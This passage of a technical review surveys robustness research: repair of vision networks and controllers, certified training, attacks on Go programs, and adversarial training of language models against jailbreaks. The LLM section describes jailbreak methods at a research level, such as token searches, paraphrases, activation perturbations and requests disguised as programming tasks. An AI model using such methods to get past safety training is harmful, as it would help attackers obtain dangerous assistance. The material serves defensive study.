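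In over 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the specification 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. It performed poorly in the early morning and behaved erratically on cloudless afternoons. It also veered off course about 1,450 metres down the runway, where a second runway crosses and hides the markings. The afternoon failures were puzzling because the images were bright and clear, but Fremont and colleagues noticed that the plane's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. When they gave the controller the plane's true position in the failed runs, it always met the specification, so the failures came from the network.

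They trained new networks on fresh images, using training sets of the original size. They then took the network trained on random images and trained it further, with 20% more images of various kinds.

| Training images | Met specification | Left runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Fresh, random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Fresh, Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Fresh, with extra weight on the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |
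| Random, plus 20% more random | 85% | – |
| Random, plus 20% from learned failure conditions | 82% | – |
| Random, plus 20% from the intersection | 73% | – |

Training on fresh images removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. But even the network given extra training at the intersection still usually strayed several metres from the centreline there, and it did worse than the other new networks along the rest of the runway.

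The last three rows provide the missing control. Images from conditions likely to cause failure helped less than the same number of random ones, and intersection images alone made the system worse. The counterexamples helped with diagnosis by revealing the shadow and the intersection, but they had no advantage over random images as extra training data. This doesn't refute the road-scene results, which measured performance only on counterexamples, because a network can improve on rare failures without improving much overall. Fremont and colleagues completed only one full cycle of the loop, and they say that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system.

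### Repair with a verifier

When Dreossi and colleagues repeated their retraining loop, the search for new counterexamples took 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they gave up on the fourth after 50. They treat the rising effort as an informal measure of assurance. It shows that failures had become rare among random scenes, but it doesn't prove that none remained, and an unlucky or hostile choice of scene could still cause one.

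A verifier can settle the question for a precisely stated specification. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the repair problem as

$$\min_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(f_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } x \in X.$$

Here $J$ measures how well the network does its normal task, and $s$ is negative exactly when the output $f_\theta(x)$ breaks the specification. The set $X$ is infinite, so there are infinitely many constraints, but the loop works with a finite list of inputs. It adjusts the weights to satisfy the constraints for the inputs on the list, uses the verifier to find an input that still breaks the specification, adds that input to the list and repeats. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the repair is complete.

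Nobody knows whether this loop always ends for neural networks with bounded inputs, which is the usual case. Boetius and colleagues proved that it ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU units, given a linear specification, because the worst violation in these models always lies at one of the finitely many corners of $X$. They also constructed a network with unbounded inputs for which the loop can run forever.

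The proofs assume that the verifier returns the worst counterexample, but most verifiers stop at the first one they find. This matters even for a model that outputs $\theta - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, where the output must not be negative and $\theta$ should be as small as possible. If $\theta$ starts at 0, the worst counterexample is $x = 1$, and repair finishes by setting $\theta = 1$. A verifier that returns any counterexample might instead produce 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each repair raises $\theta$ just enough to cover the latest input, so $\theta$ stays below 1/2 and repair never finishes.

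Boetius and colleagues collected 34 repair problems for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, and 50 for an MNIST classifier. Repairing with the worst counterexample usually took fewer rounds, but finding it took so long that repairing with the first one found was faster in most cases. On MNIST, a PGD attack was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found larger violations. A sensible procedure is therefore to repair with attacks until they find no more counterexamples, and only then run the verifier.

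A verifier's result is only as reliable as its code. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts could find. Three well-established verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou) wrongly certified some of these networks as robust around inputs where a counterexample existed. Marabou did so in 19 of 20 cases on two vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a faulty assumption about pooling layers, which their developers have since fixed. The tests found no false proofs on most of the networks.

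### Patching a controller

Controllers are harder to correct because the action that causes a crash may come many steps before it. A car may already be going too fast to stop when an obstacle comes within range, so correcting its last action would not prevent the crash. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ReachECO, a method for controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each.

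ReachECO computes a region that contains every state the system could reach after each step. If the region includes an unsafe state, the method looks for a different action at the latest step. If no action at that step avoids the unsafe state, it goes back a step and looks for a longer safe sequence. A solver then chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements found so far, and the process continues from the earliest step affected. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, though possibly without a repair, and that any controller it returns as repaired is safe for the period checked.

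One test compared ReachECO with fine-tuning on an adaptive cruise control task, where a car must not hit the one in front. Both methods were given in advance the states from which a crash was unavoidable. ReachECO repaired and verified the controllers in 2 seconds on average and changed 8% of their behaviour, while a loop of verification and fine-tuning took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Without this information, ReachECO took 19 seconds, and a fine-tuning method that also lacked it produced no controller that was safe in every test.

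Local patches change behaviour only inside the repaired cells, so unlike retraining, they can't spoil behaviour far from the failure. But the cruise control task has only two state variables, distance and relative speed. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the main challenge, and a camera image has thousands of values.

### Training on the verifier's bound

Certified training brings the verifier's kind of calculation into every training step. For each image, the true worst-case loss $L^*$ lies between two quantities that a computer can find:

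$$L_{\text{attack}} \le L^* \le L_{\text{bound}}.$$

Adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to find a lower bound on the worst-case loss, then minimises that bound. Certified training minimises an upper bound, so a low value guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can cause a high loss.

Interval bound propagation is the usual way to compute the upper bound. Each pixel value $x_i$ becomes the interval from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$, and every layer converts its input intervals into output intervals. The loss then uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others.

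The intervals are often much too wide. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer. Training can find weights that keep the intervals narrow, but this restricts the network and lowers its clean accuracy.

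Current methods therefore mix the two quantities. In Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the network learns partly from a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The loss of this method, AD-CERT, is

$$(1 - \alpha)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, p(x + \delta)\right] + \alpha L_{\text{bound}},$$

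where $\delta$ is a PGD perturbation. The network has to reproduce under attack the probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean image. The table shows results on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 2/255 | 67.5% | – | 56.0% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
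| Interval bounds only | 8/255 | 48.5% | – | 35.3% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |

The teachers' zeros mean that the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The teachers may well be robust on many images. For the AD-CERT network at 8/255, the accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy are within a point of each other, so its true robustness is almost exactly known. Its clean accuracy is 20 points lower than the teacher's. Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks, but at 8/255 an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a higher certified accuracy of 40.4%.

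### Go programs and new opponents

Developers can't prove that a Go program is robust, so they have to find its weaknesses and train them away. This may fix only the failures they find and leave others of the same kind. Go is a good game for testing this concern because the best programs are far stronger than any person and each turn allows only a limited set of moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent solely to defeat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It won 97% of its games, although amateurs can beat it. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's developer then started a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from such positions. The retrained program no longer lost to that opponent.

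Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case convolutions were the cause of the vulnerability. The table gives the win rates of opponents trained against each defended program. Visits measure how much the program searches before each move, and 64 are enough for the retrained KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

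| Defence | Opponent's strategy | Visits | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last opponent | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, new opponent | Ring | 512 | 81% |
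| Nine rounds, new opponent | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The results support the objection well. Almost every successful attack was another version of the ring, with a different size or a different group inside it. These differences are slight to people, and a novice can learn the general defence from a short explanation. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had seen. In the one new strategy, KataGo gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position stops it from taking stones back, which shows that other kinds of failure were also possible.

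But retraining made attacks harder. The new opponent that faced the nine-round program won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original opponent's success had carried over to higher visit counts. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also reports that opponents needed more computation to gain each point of win rate against a retrained KataGo, and suggests that much more retraining might make attacks impractical. The obstacle is generating enough attacks, since training the opponents took 18 times as much computation as training the defence in the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computation.

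### Forgetting, and a case that generalises

Later rounds of retraining can undo earlier fixes. KataGo still beat all its earlier opponents after nine rounds, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to a training window long enough to include games from every round.

Retrained networks can lose earlier gains even when the old counterexamples stay in the training data. Dreossi and colleagues kept all the counterexamples they had added, and in each round they trained four networks with different numbers of new ones. On test counterexamples from the first round, the original network had a precision of 70%. The retrained networks had 76% to 82% after one round, 73% to 86% after two and 71% to 84% after three, so some third-round networks had lost most of the first round's gain. Precision on ordinary scenes stayed above 98% throughout, so developers would have to retest on the old counterexamples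 to notice the loss.

Retraining generalises better when the task follows an exact rule and a program can generate unlimited examples. In *Teaching by Failure*, Vejendla (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to three digits, sort short lists and check whether brackets match. In each of five rounds, a script generated 50,000 new problems, a checker found the wrong answers, and training continued on the old data plus the corrected failures. Vejendla measured accuracy across a range of longer problems on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for addition rose from 0.02 to 0.61, compared with 0.09 for training on randomly generated problems. The score for sorting rose from 0.05 to 0.68.

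These scores somewhat overstate the generalisation. The script produced longer numbers in each round, up to about 11 digits by the last, so the network had already trained on some of the supposedly new lengths in the test. Part of the gain may come from this schedule rather than from selecting failures, although a conventional curriculum of increasing lengths scored only 0.15. The skill also transferred poorly to subtraction. Without further training, the addition network solved 5.2% of subtraction problems, compared with 0.1% for the network trained only on short additions.

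## Adversarial training of language models

A large language model receives a text, called a prompt, and writes an answer one token at a time. Developers train it to refuse requests for dangerous help, but some prompts, known as jailbreaks, make it comply anyway. A jailbreak is a counterexample, and developers can retrain the model on it as they would retrain a vision network on a road scene it got wrong. But finding a jailbreak usually takes far more computation than perturbing an image.

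### What changes when the input is text

PGD can change a pixel value by any small amount, but it can't change a token this way because tokens are discrete. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of thousands of numbers, and the gradient with respect to those numbers is easy to compute. However, following the gradient usually leads to an embedding that matches no token, so an attacker who has to submit real text must search among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens to add to a prompt.

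Text also has no natural norm for measuring the size of an edit. Changing "legal" to "illegal" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it, so no single perturbation budget separates harmless edits from important ones.

An image classifier fails if a perturbation changes the label it gives. For safety training, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any harmful output as a failure, whatever the prompt, so an adversarial prompt need not keep the meaning of an original one.

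A request has many possible harmful answers, so making one of them improbable is not enough. The usual loss, which Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, trace to earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues, has three terms:

$$\log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid \hat{x}) - \log p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x}) - \log p_\theta(y_0 \mid x_0).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the attacked prompt, $\tilde{y}$ a harmful answer and $y$ a safe one, usually a refusal. Training lowers the probability of $\tilde{y}$ and raises that of $y$. The last term keeps the model useful by training it to give a good answer $y_0$ to an ordinary request $x_0$. This term has to offset strong pressure from the harmful-answer term, which has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of $\tilde{y}$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ lowers the loss by 13.8, even though the model was already very unlikely to produce that answer.

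### Training on prompts

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a pool of adversarial prompts and refreshes it during training, much as Szegedy and colleagues did with images. Training a model with 7 billion parameters this way took 16 hours on eight A100 processors. Training on paraphrased requests takes far less compute, because another language model can write the paraphrases.

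Dékány and colleagues compared two kinds of adversarial training on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. After R2D2, which trains on optimised strings of tokens, attacks using such strings never succeeded, but paraphrases succeeded on 65% of harmful requests. After training on paraphrases, token-string attacks succeeded on 55% of requests and paraphrases on 2.5%. An attacker who could choose among seven kinds of attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests in both cases. These results fit the familiar objection that retraining fixes only the failures already found.

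### Perturbing embeddings and activations

PGD can be used again if the attack does not have to produce real text. Continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues proposed in 2024, perturbs the token embeddings. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations, the numbers that the hidden layers compute. Researchers hope that many different prompts lead to harmful answers through similar internal states, so that training against those states also protects against prompts nobody has found.

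Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the network up to a chosen layer and $g_\theta$ the rest. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, replicated latent adversarial training with the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < \epsilon} \; L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta), y\right) - L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta), \tilde{y}\right),$$

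averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss of an answer, so it is high when the answer is improbable. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ in the activations that makes the safe answer $y$ improbable and the harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ probable. Training then changes the weights to reverse this while $\delta$ is still in place. Suppose the safe answer has a loss of 0.5 and the harmful one 3.0, a difference of −2.5. If an attack changes the losses to 2.0 and 1.0, the difference rises to 1.0, and the weight update tries to bring it back down.

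They limited the length of $\delta$ to 6.0 and applied it at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Four weight updates followed each 16-step PGD attack. Training ran for 500 steps and changed only a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. With a rank of 64, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 524,288 trainable numbers, about 3% as many as the matrix itself has.

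The next table gives scores before and after this training. Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers under twelve jailbreaks, as rated by automated judges. Fluency measures how well the model writes when it receives a harmful request.

| Model | Safety | Following instructions | Knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 100 → 95.2 |
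| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 100 → 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 99.8 → 100 |

The Llama model's safety score makes the result look better than it is, because the model had largely lost the ability to follow instructions and garbled text also counts as harmless. The Qwen model kept nearly all its abilities but gained much less safety.

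Assogba and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune latent adversarial training for each model. The objective they state also lacks a term for ordinary requests, which may explain part of the damage. But Dékány and colleagues had trouble with the method too. They tested a published Llama 3 model trained with it, and at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests. When they retrained the model with the official code, the figure was 67.5%. The method can work but seems hard to tune.

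### Mixing prompts and perturbations

MixAT paraphrases a harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. The set of inputs it searches is

$$\left\{ x' + \delta \; : \; x' \in R(x), \; \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \right\},$$

where $R(x)$ contains the paraphrases of request $x$. The paraphrase moves the search to a distant region that a small perturbation of the original could not reach, and PGD then explores that region cheaply. By default, half of the batches start from paraphrases and half from the plain requests.

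The table shows results on 40 harmful requests and 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. "Broken" is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of the seven kinds of attack succeeded, and "answered" is the share of harmless requests the model did not refuse.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, broken | Llama 3 8B, answered | Qwen 2.5 14B, broken | Qwen 2.5 14B, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
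| None added | 90.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Paraphrases | 70.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Embeddings | 82.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| Activations | 67.5% | 84.4% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| MixAT with token search | 15.0% | 47.6% | 5.0% | 46.8% |

The gain in robustness is large, even allowing for the small test, in which each request counts for 2.5 points. However, both MixAT models refused about 60% of the harmless requests, which would make them irritating to use for anything near a sensitive subject. Llama's score on a test of conversation and instruction following also dropped from 73.3 to 55.6. Most of this damage does not show up on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where Llama's score fell only from 60.8% to 59.1%.

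The perturbations have to be computed on the current network as it trains. When Dékány and colleagues instead computed all the attacks in advance on the original Llama model, the share of requests on which an attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%. Training Llama with their standard method cost about \$8 on one H200 processor. Adding a token search to a tenth of the training examples raised the cost to \$64.

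Developers can also adjust the strength of the defence after training by multiplying the adapter by a constant. On Zephyr, constants between 0.5 and 1.0 kept most of the robustness with little loss of ability.

### A wider range of attacks

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training has two sources of error. The attack around each training prompt is weak, which embedding perturbations largely address, and the training prompts cover too little of what people might write. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second language model to generate 1,000 prompts that could plausibly lead to a given harmful answer, keeps the 16 most effective, and perturbs their embeddings during training.

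They tested it on Llama 3 8B with 100 harmful requests. The version of MixAT in the table includes the token search.

| Training | Token search | Automated rewriting | Random variation | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
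| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

"Any attack" also counts plain requests repeated many times. One new kind of attack broke MixAT on most requests, although MixAT had looked strong against every attack in its original tests. But DAT's advantage comes entirely from the generated prompts, and it had trained on prompts from the same kind of generator. MixAT did about as well on the other attacks in the table. The comparison shows that wider coverage helps against the added kind of attack, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that neither method had seen.

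*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested such an attack, which disguises requests as programming tasks. On Llama 3 8B, DAT reduced the average harm score (0 to 100) only from 22.3 to 19.0. Ordinary latent adversarial training did no better, at 19.2.

Chen and colleagues blame the attacker's fixed target. If every perturbation pushes the model towards the same harmful answer, training covers only one way of failing. Their method, from October 2026, needs no harmful answers. It inserts 64 different perturbations $v_1, \dots, v_{64}$ at layer 10 and measures how far each one shifts the activations at layer 20, averaged over eight harmful prompts. These average shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the attacker maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

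$$\max_{v_1, \dots, v_{64}} \; \lVert C \rVert_* \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert v_k \rVert_2 = 1.$$

Rewarding a high nuclear norm favours shifts that are both large and different from one another. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all the perturbations, and to answer harmless ones as the original model would.

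In one run, the share of perturbed answers that a judge rated harmful rose from 17% to about 70% within a few steps, even though the objective does not refer to harm and a large shift might have produced only nonsense. The harmful answers also became more varied, as measured by semantic entropy.

The table gives the average harm score over seven kinds of attack and the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that each model refused.

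| Training | Harm, Qwen 2.5 7B | Harm, Llama 3 8B | Harm, Mistral 7B | Refused, Qwen | Refused, Llama | Refused, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Latent, fixed target | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 | 21.5% | 38.4% | 4.7% |
| DAT | 8.7 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 15.4% | 27.4% | 3.3% |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 12.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |

Average accuracy on tests of general ability fell by 0.8 to 2.6 points. On Llama, about two thirds of the improvement over fixed-target training comes from the programming attack, where the harm score fell to 8.3. This is encouraging because the method had no examples of this attack, though some of its perturbations produced answers written as code.

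The refusal figures may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because training included 1,000 other prompts from the same benchmark of harmless requests. The method also needs tuning, and the perturbations used for Qwen were ten times as strong as those for the other two models. Chen and colleagues attribute the robustness to the variety of the perturbations, because the 64 most dissimilar out of 512 worked as well as all 512. They did not try 64 similar ones, so the number of perturbations could still be part of the explanation.

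### Reducing the computation

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, make latent adversarial training cheaper in two ways. They freeze the whole network and train only a small correction to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The rows of $R$ define a small number of directions, and the correction replaces the part of $h$ along those directions with a learned value. For Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves about half a million trainable parameters. The method also computes each attack on a copy of the network without the quarter of internal units that matter least to the loss, then applies the attack to the full network.

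The experiments used language models as classifiers, for example to decide whether a film review is positive, so the results do not cover refusals in conversation. The table shows how often a token-search attack on film reviews succeeded.

| Model | None added | Prompt pool | Embeddings | Activations | Low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
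| Pythia 1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% |

The low-rank method used an average of 29.6% less computation per step than full latent training. The reduction was 41% on Qwen but only 16% on Llama, the largest model, where it would help most. All three models were also less robust after low-rank training than after full latent training. On Qwen, even attacks that added random tokens succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 6% after full latent training. The low-rank method makes most sense when memory is limited, since it cut peak memory use by 57% to 74%.

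On Pythia, the attack succeeded 33% of the time after training with a quarter of the copy's units removed, but 89% of the time with half removed, because attacks computed on such a small copy no longer transferred to the full network.

### Weak points in the tests

All these results are for open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests are based on the answer to a single prompt. In a long conversation, a person can approach a harmful request gradually, and Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that defences did not yet withstand human attackers over several turns. The papers on the newer methods above report no results for such conversations. These methods also train on single requests, so there is little reason to assume that their robustness carries over to several turns.

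If each of a model's answers has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Dékány and colleagues found that making a MixAT model's word choice more random hardly changed the average attack success rate, but made it more likely that at least one of ten attempts would produce a harmful answer.

Most evaluations also use a fixed list of attacks, which has the same weakness as testing an image defence with PGD alone. Some of the attacks adjust their prompts to the model's answers, but they do not account for how the defence works. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) describe robustness to adaptive attackers as underexplored and build an attacker that learns from its successes against each defended model. Until such tests are routine, the success rates above are best read as lower limits on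 what a determined attacker could achieve.

Automated judges can also overstate how often attacks succeed. Simko and colleagues wrote answers that sound harmful but contain nothing usable, and found that the judges tended to rate them as serious violations. An attack counted as successful may therefore give the attacker no real help. As a defence, they trained models to prefer these useless answers to usable ones whenever a refusal fails, while still penalising both. This reduced the average success rate of attacks in most settings.

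## Combining the three measures

Adversarial training reduces a network's errors under attack, and abstention is meant to catch some of those that remain, so using both should work better than using either alone. In July 2026, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt tested this in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with six established forms of adversarial training, each with four kinds of image augmentation and three random seeds.

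IKL-AT, one of the strongest methods, is related to TRADES but uses a modified divergence. Compared with plain PGD training, it raised average accuracy on clean and AutoAttack images, weighted equally, from 68.05% to 69.90%. But the selective prediction score, where lower is better, worsened from 7.85 to 8.00.

### Errors that get past the threshold

That score is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, which comes from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. At each threshold, it takes the number of wrong answers the system gives and divides it by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones. AUGRC is the average of this share over all levels of coverage, from answering nothing to answering everything. If $a$ is the accuracy and $A$ is the probability that a random wrong answer has higher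 uncertainty than a random right one, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - A)\, a (1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2} (1 - a)^2.$$

The first term comes from ranking mistakes, and the second would remain even with a perfect ranking. If an attack leaves 55 of 100 answers right, AUGRC is 10.1% when every wrong answer is more uncertain than every right one, and 22.5% when the order is random.

An older measure used by Galil and El-Yaniv divides the number of errors by the number of answers given. If the most confident answer is wrong, the error rate at the strictest threshold is therefore 100%. Traub and colleagues object that this gives confident errors too much weight. Switching to AUGRC changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

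However, a few confident errors can make a user's limit on risk impossible to meet. Suppose three of the 45 wrong answers are the most confident, and the other 42 are less confident than every right answer. $A$ is still 0.93 and AUGRC rises only to 11.8, but no threshold can keep the error rate at 5%. Even when the system accepts all 55 right answers, the three errors make up 5.2% of the accepted answers, and a stricter threshold only increases their share.

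The benchmark shows a similar problem. At 5% risk, TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (TRADES-AWP) could answer 26% of attacked images, IKL-AT 23%, and TRADES-EMFF, a variant with Dirichlet outputs, 18%. With a perfect ranking, they could have answered 53% to 58%.

The next table shows results for clean and attacked images separately, averaged over the four augmentations. The last row shows evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), the remedy that Sournac and colleagues propose.

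| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Clean AUGRC | Attacked AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.5% | 51.6% | 3.17 | 12.53 |
| IKL-AT | 84.0% | 55.8% | 4.16 | 11.83 |
| TRADES-AWP | 85.5% | 55.1% | 3.59 | 11.76 |
| EV-AT | 87.7% | 56.0% | 2.47 | 10.57 |

IKL-AT has a better AUGRC than PGD training on attacked images and a worse one on clean images. Its ranking is worse on both, with $A$ at 0.79 instead of 0.85 on clean images and 0.92 instead of 0.97 on attacked ones. Under attack, its accuracy is four points higher, which outweighs the poorer ranking. It has no accuracy gain on clean images, so its worse AUGRC there comes entirely from the poorer ranking.

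Oddly, the rankings are better under attack than on clean images. This is probably because the standard AutoAttack code returns the original image when none of its attacks succeeds, so correct predictions keep their clean confidence, whereas PGD perturbs every image. With one of the augmentations, the PGD-trained network had an AUGRC of 12.2 under AutoAttack and 15.5 under 100 PGD steps, although AutoAttack causes more errors. The coverage figures of 18% to 26% also come from AutoAttack, so they may be too favourable.

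### Evidential adversarial training

EV-AT combines elements of all three families in one loss. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, training uses adversarial examples, and a smoothness penalty limits how far an attack can move the output. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the clean image to get the Dirichlet parameters $\alpha$, and take their logarithms, $\eta = \log \alpha$.
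2. Start from a random point within the budget and take PGD steps that increase $D(\eta, \eta_{\text{adv}})$, the divergence between the clean and attacked log parameters. This attack needs no label.
3. Update the weights to lower

$$L_{\text{EV}}(\alpha, y) + \beta\, D(\eta, \eta_{\text{adv}}).$$

The first term rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others. The second is the drift penalty, which uses the same divergence as IKL-AT.

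Limiting changes in the log parameters stabilises both the prediction and the amount of evidence behind it. Sournac and colleagues prove that if no log parameter moves by more than $\rho$, the total of the Dirichlet parameters changes by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$ and each average probability by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$. For example, the parameters (9, 2, 1) give the first class a probability of 0.75 and the prediction a vacuity of 0.25. With $\rho = 0.1$, an attack cannot lower that probability below 0.61 or move the vacuity outside the range 0.23 to 0.28.

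EV-AT reached an average accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for TRADES-AWP, the best earlier compromise. Its accuracy under attack was almost the same as IKL-AT's, so its accuracy gain over that method comes from clean images. With basic augmentation, EV-AT also correctly classified 79.9% of images with common corruptions, compared with 76.7% for IKL-AT.

The evidence that uncertainty improves under attack is weaker. When Sournac and colleagues used entropy as the uncertainty measure for every method and attacked with 100 PGD steps, EV-AT's AUGRC on attacked images was 13.14 with one augmentation and 13.16 with another, compared with 13.41 and 13.28 for TRADES-AWP. Most of EV-AT's remaining advantage was on clean images. All the attacks in the benchmark targeted the label, so the results do not show how EV-AT would cope with an attacker who tries to make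 its errors look confident.

The ablations, in which one part at a time is removed or replaced, used a single augmentation.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Average | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EV-AT | 86.9% | 56.2% | 71.51% | 6.67 |
| No drift penalty | 39.3% | 1.0% | 20.11% | 37.67 |
| No weight perturbation | 87.0% | 50.0% | 68.46% | 8.21 |
| Cross-entropy as clean loss | 83.9% | 55.2% | 69.56% | 7.88 |
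| Attack on cross-entropy | 87.6% | 54.9% | 71.26% | 6.38 |
| Penalty on average probabilities | 91.7% | 37.6% | 64.64% | 10.43 |

Nearly all the robustness depends on the drift penalty, the only term in the loss that uses the attacked images. But the fall in average accuracy to 20.11% without it overstates its contribution. An undefended network averages about 47%, because it classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and almost none under AutoAttack. The clean accuracy of 39% without the penalty therefore suggests that training itself went wrong, perhaps because evidential training can stall.

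The other parts of EV-AT matter less. Adversarial weight perturbation, borrowed from earlier work, adds three points of average accuracy, and the evidential loss adds two. The special attack on the evidence adds almost nothing, since an ordinary attack on the cross-entropy gives a slightly better AUGRC.

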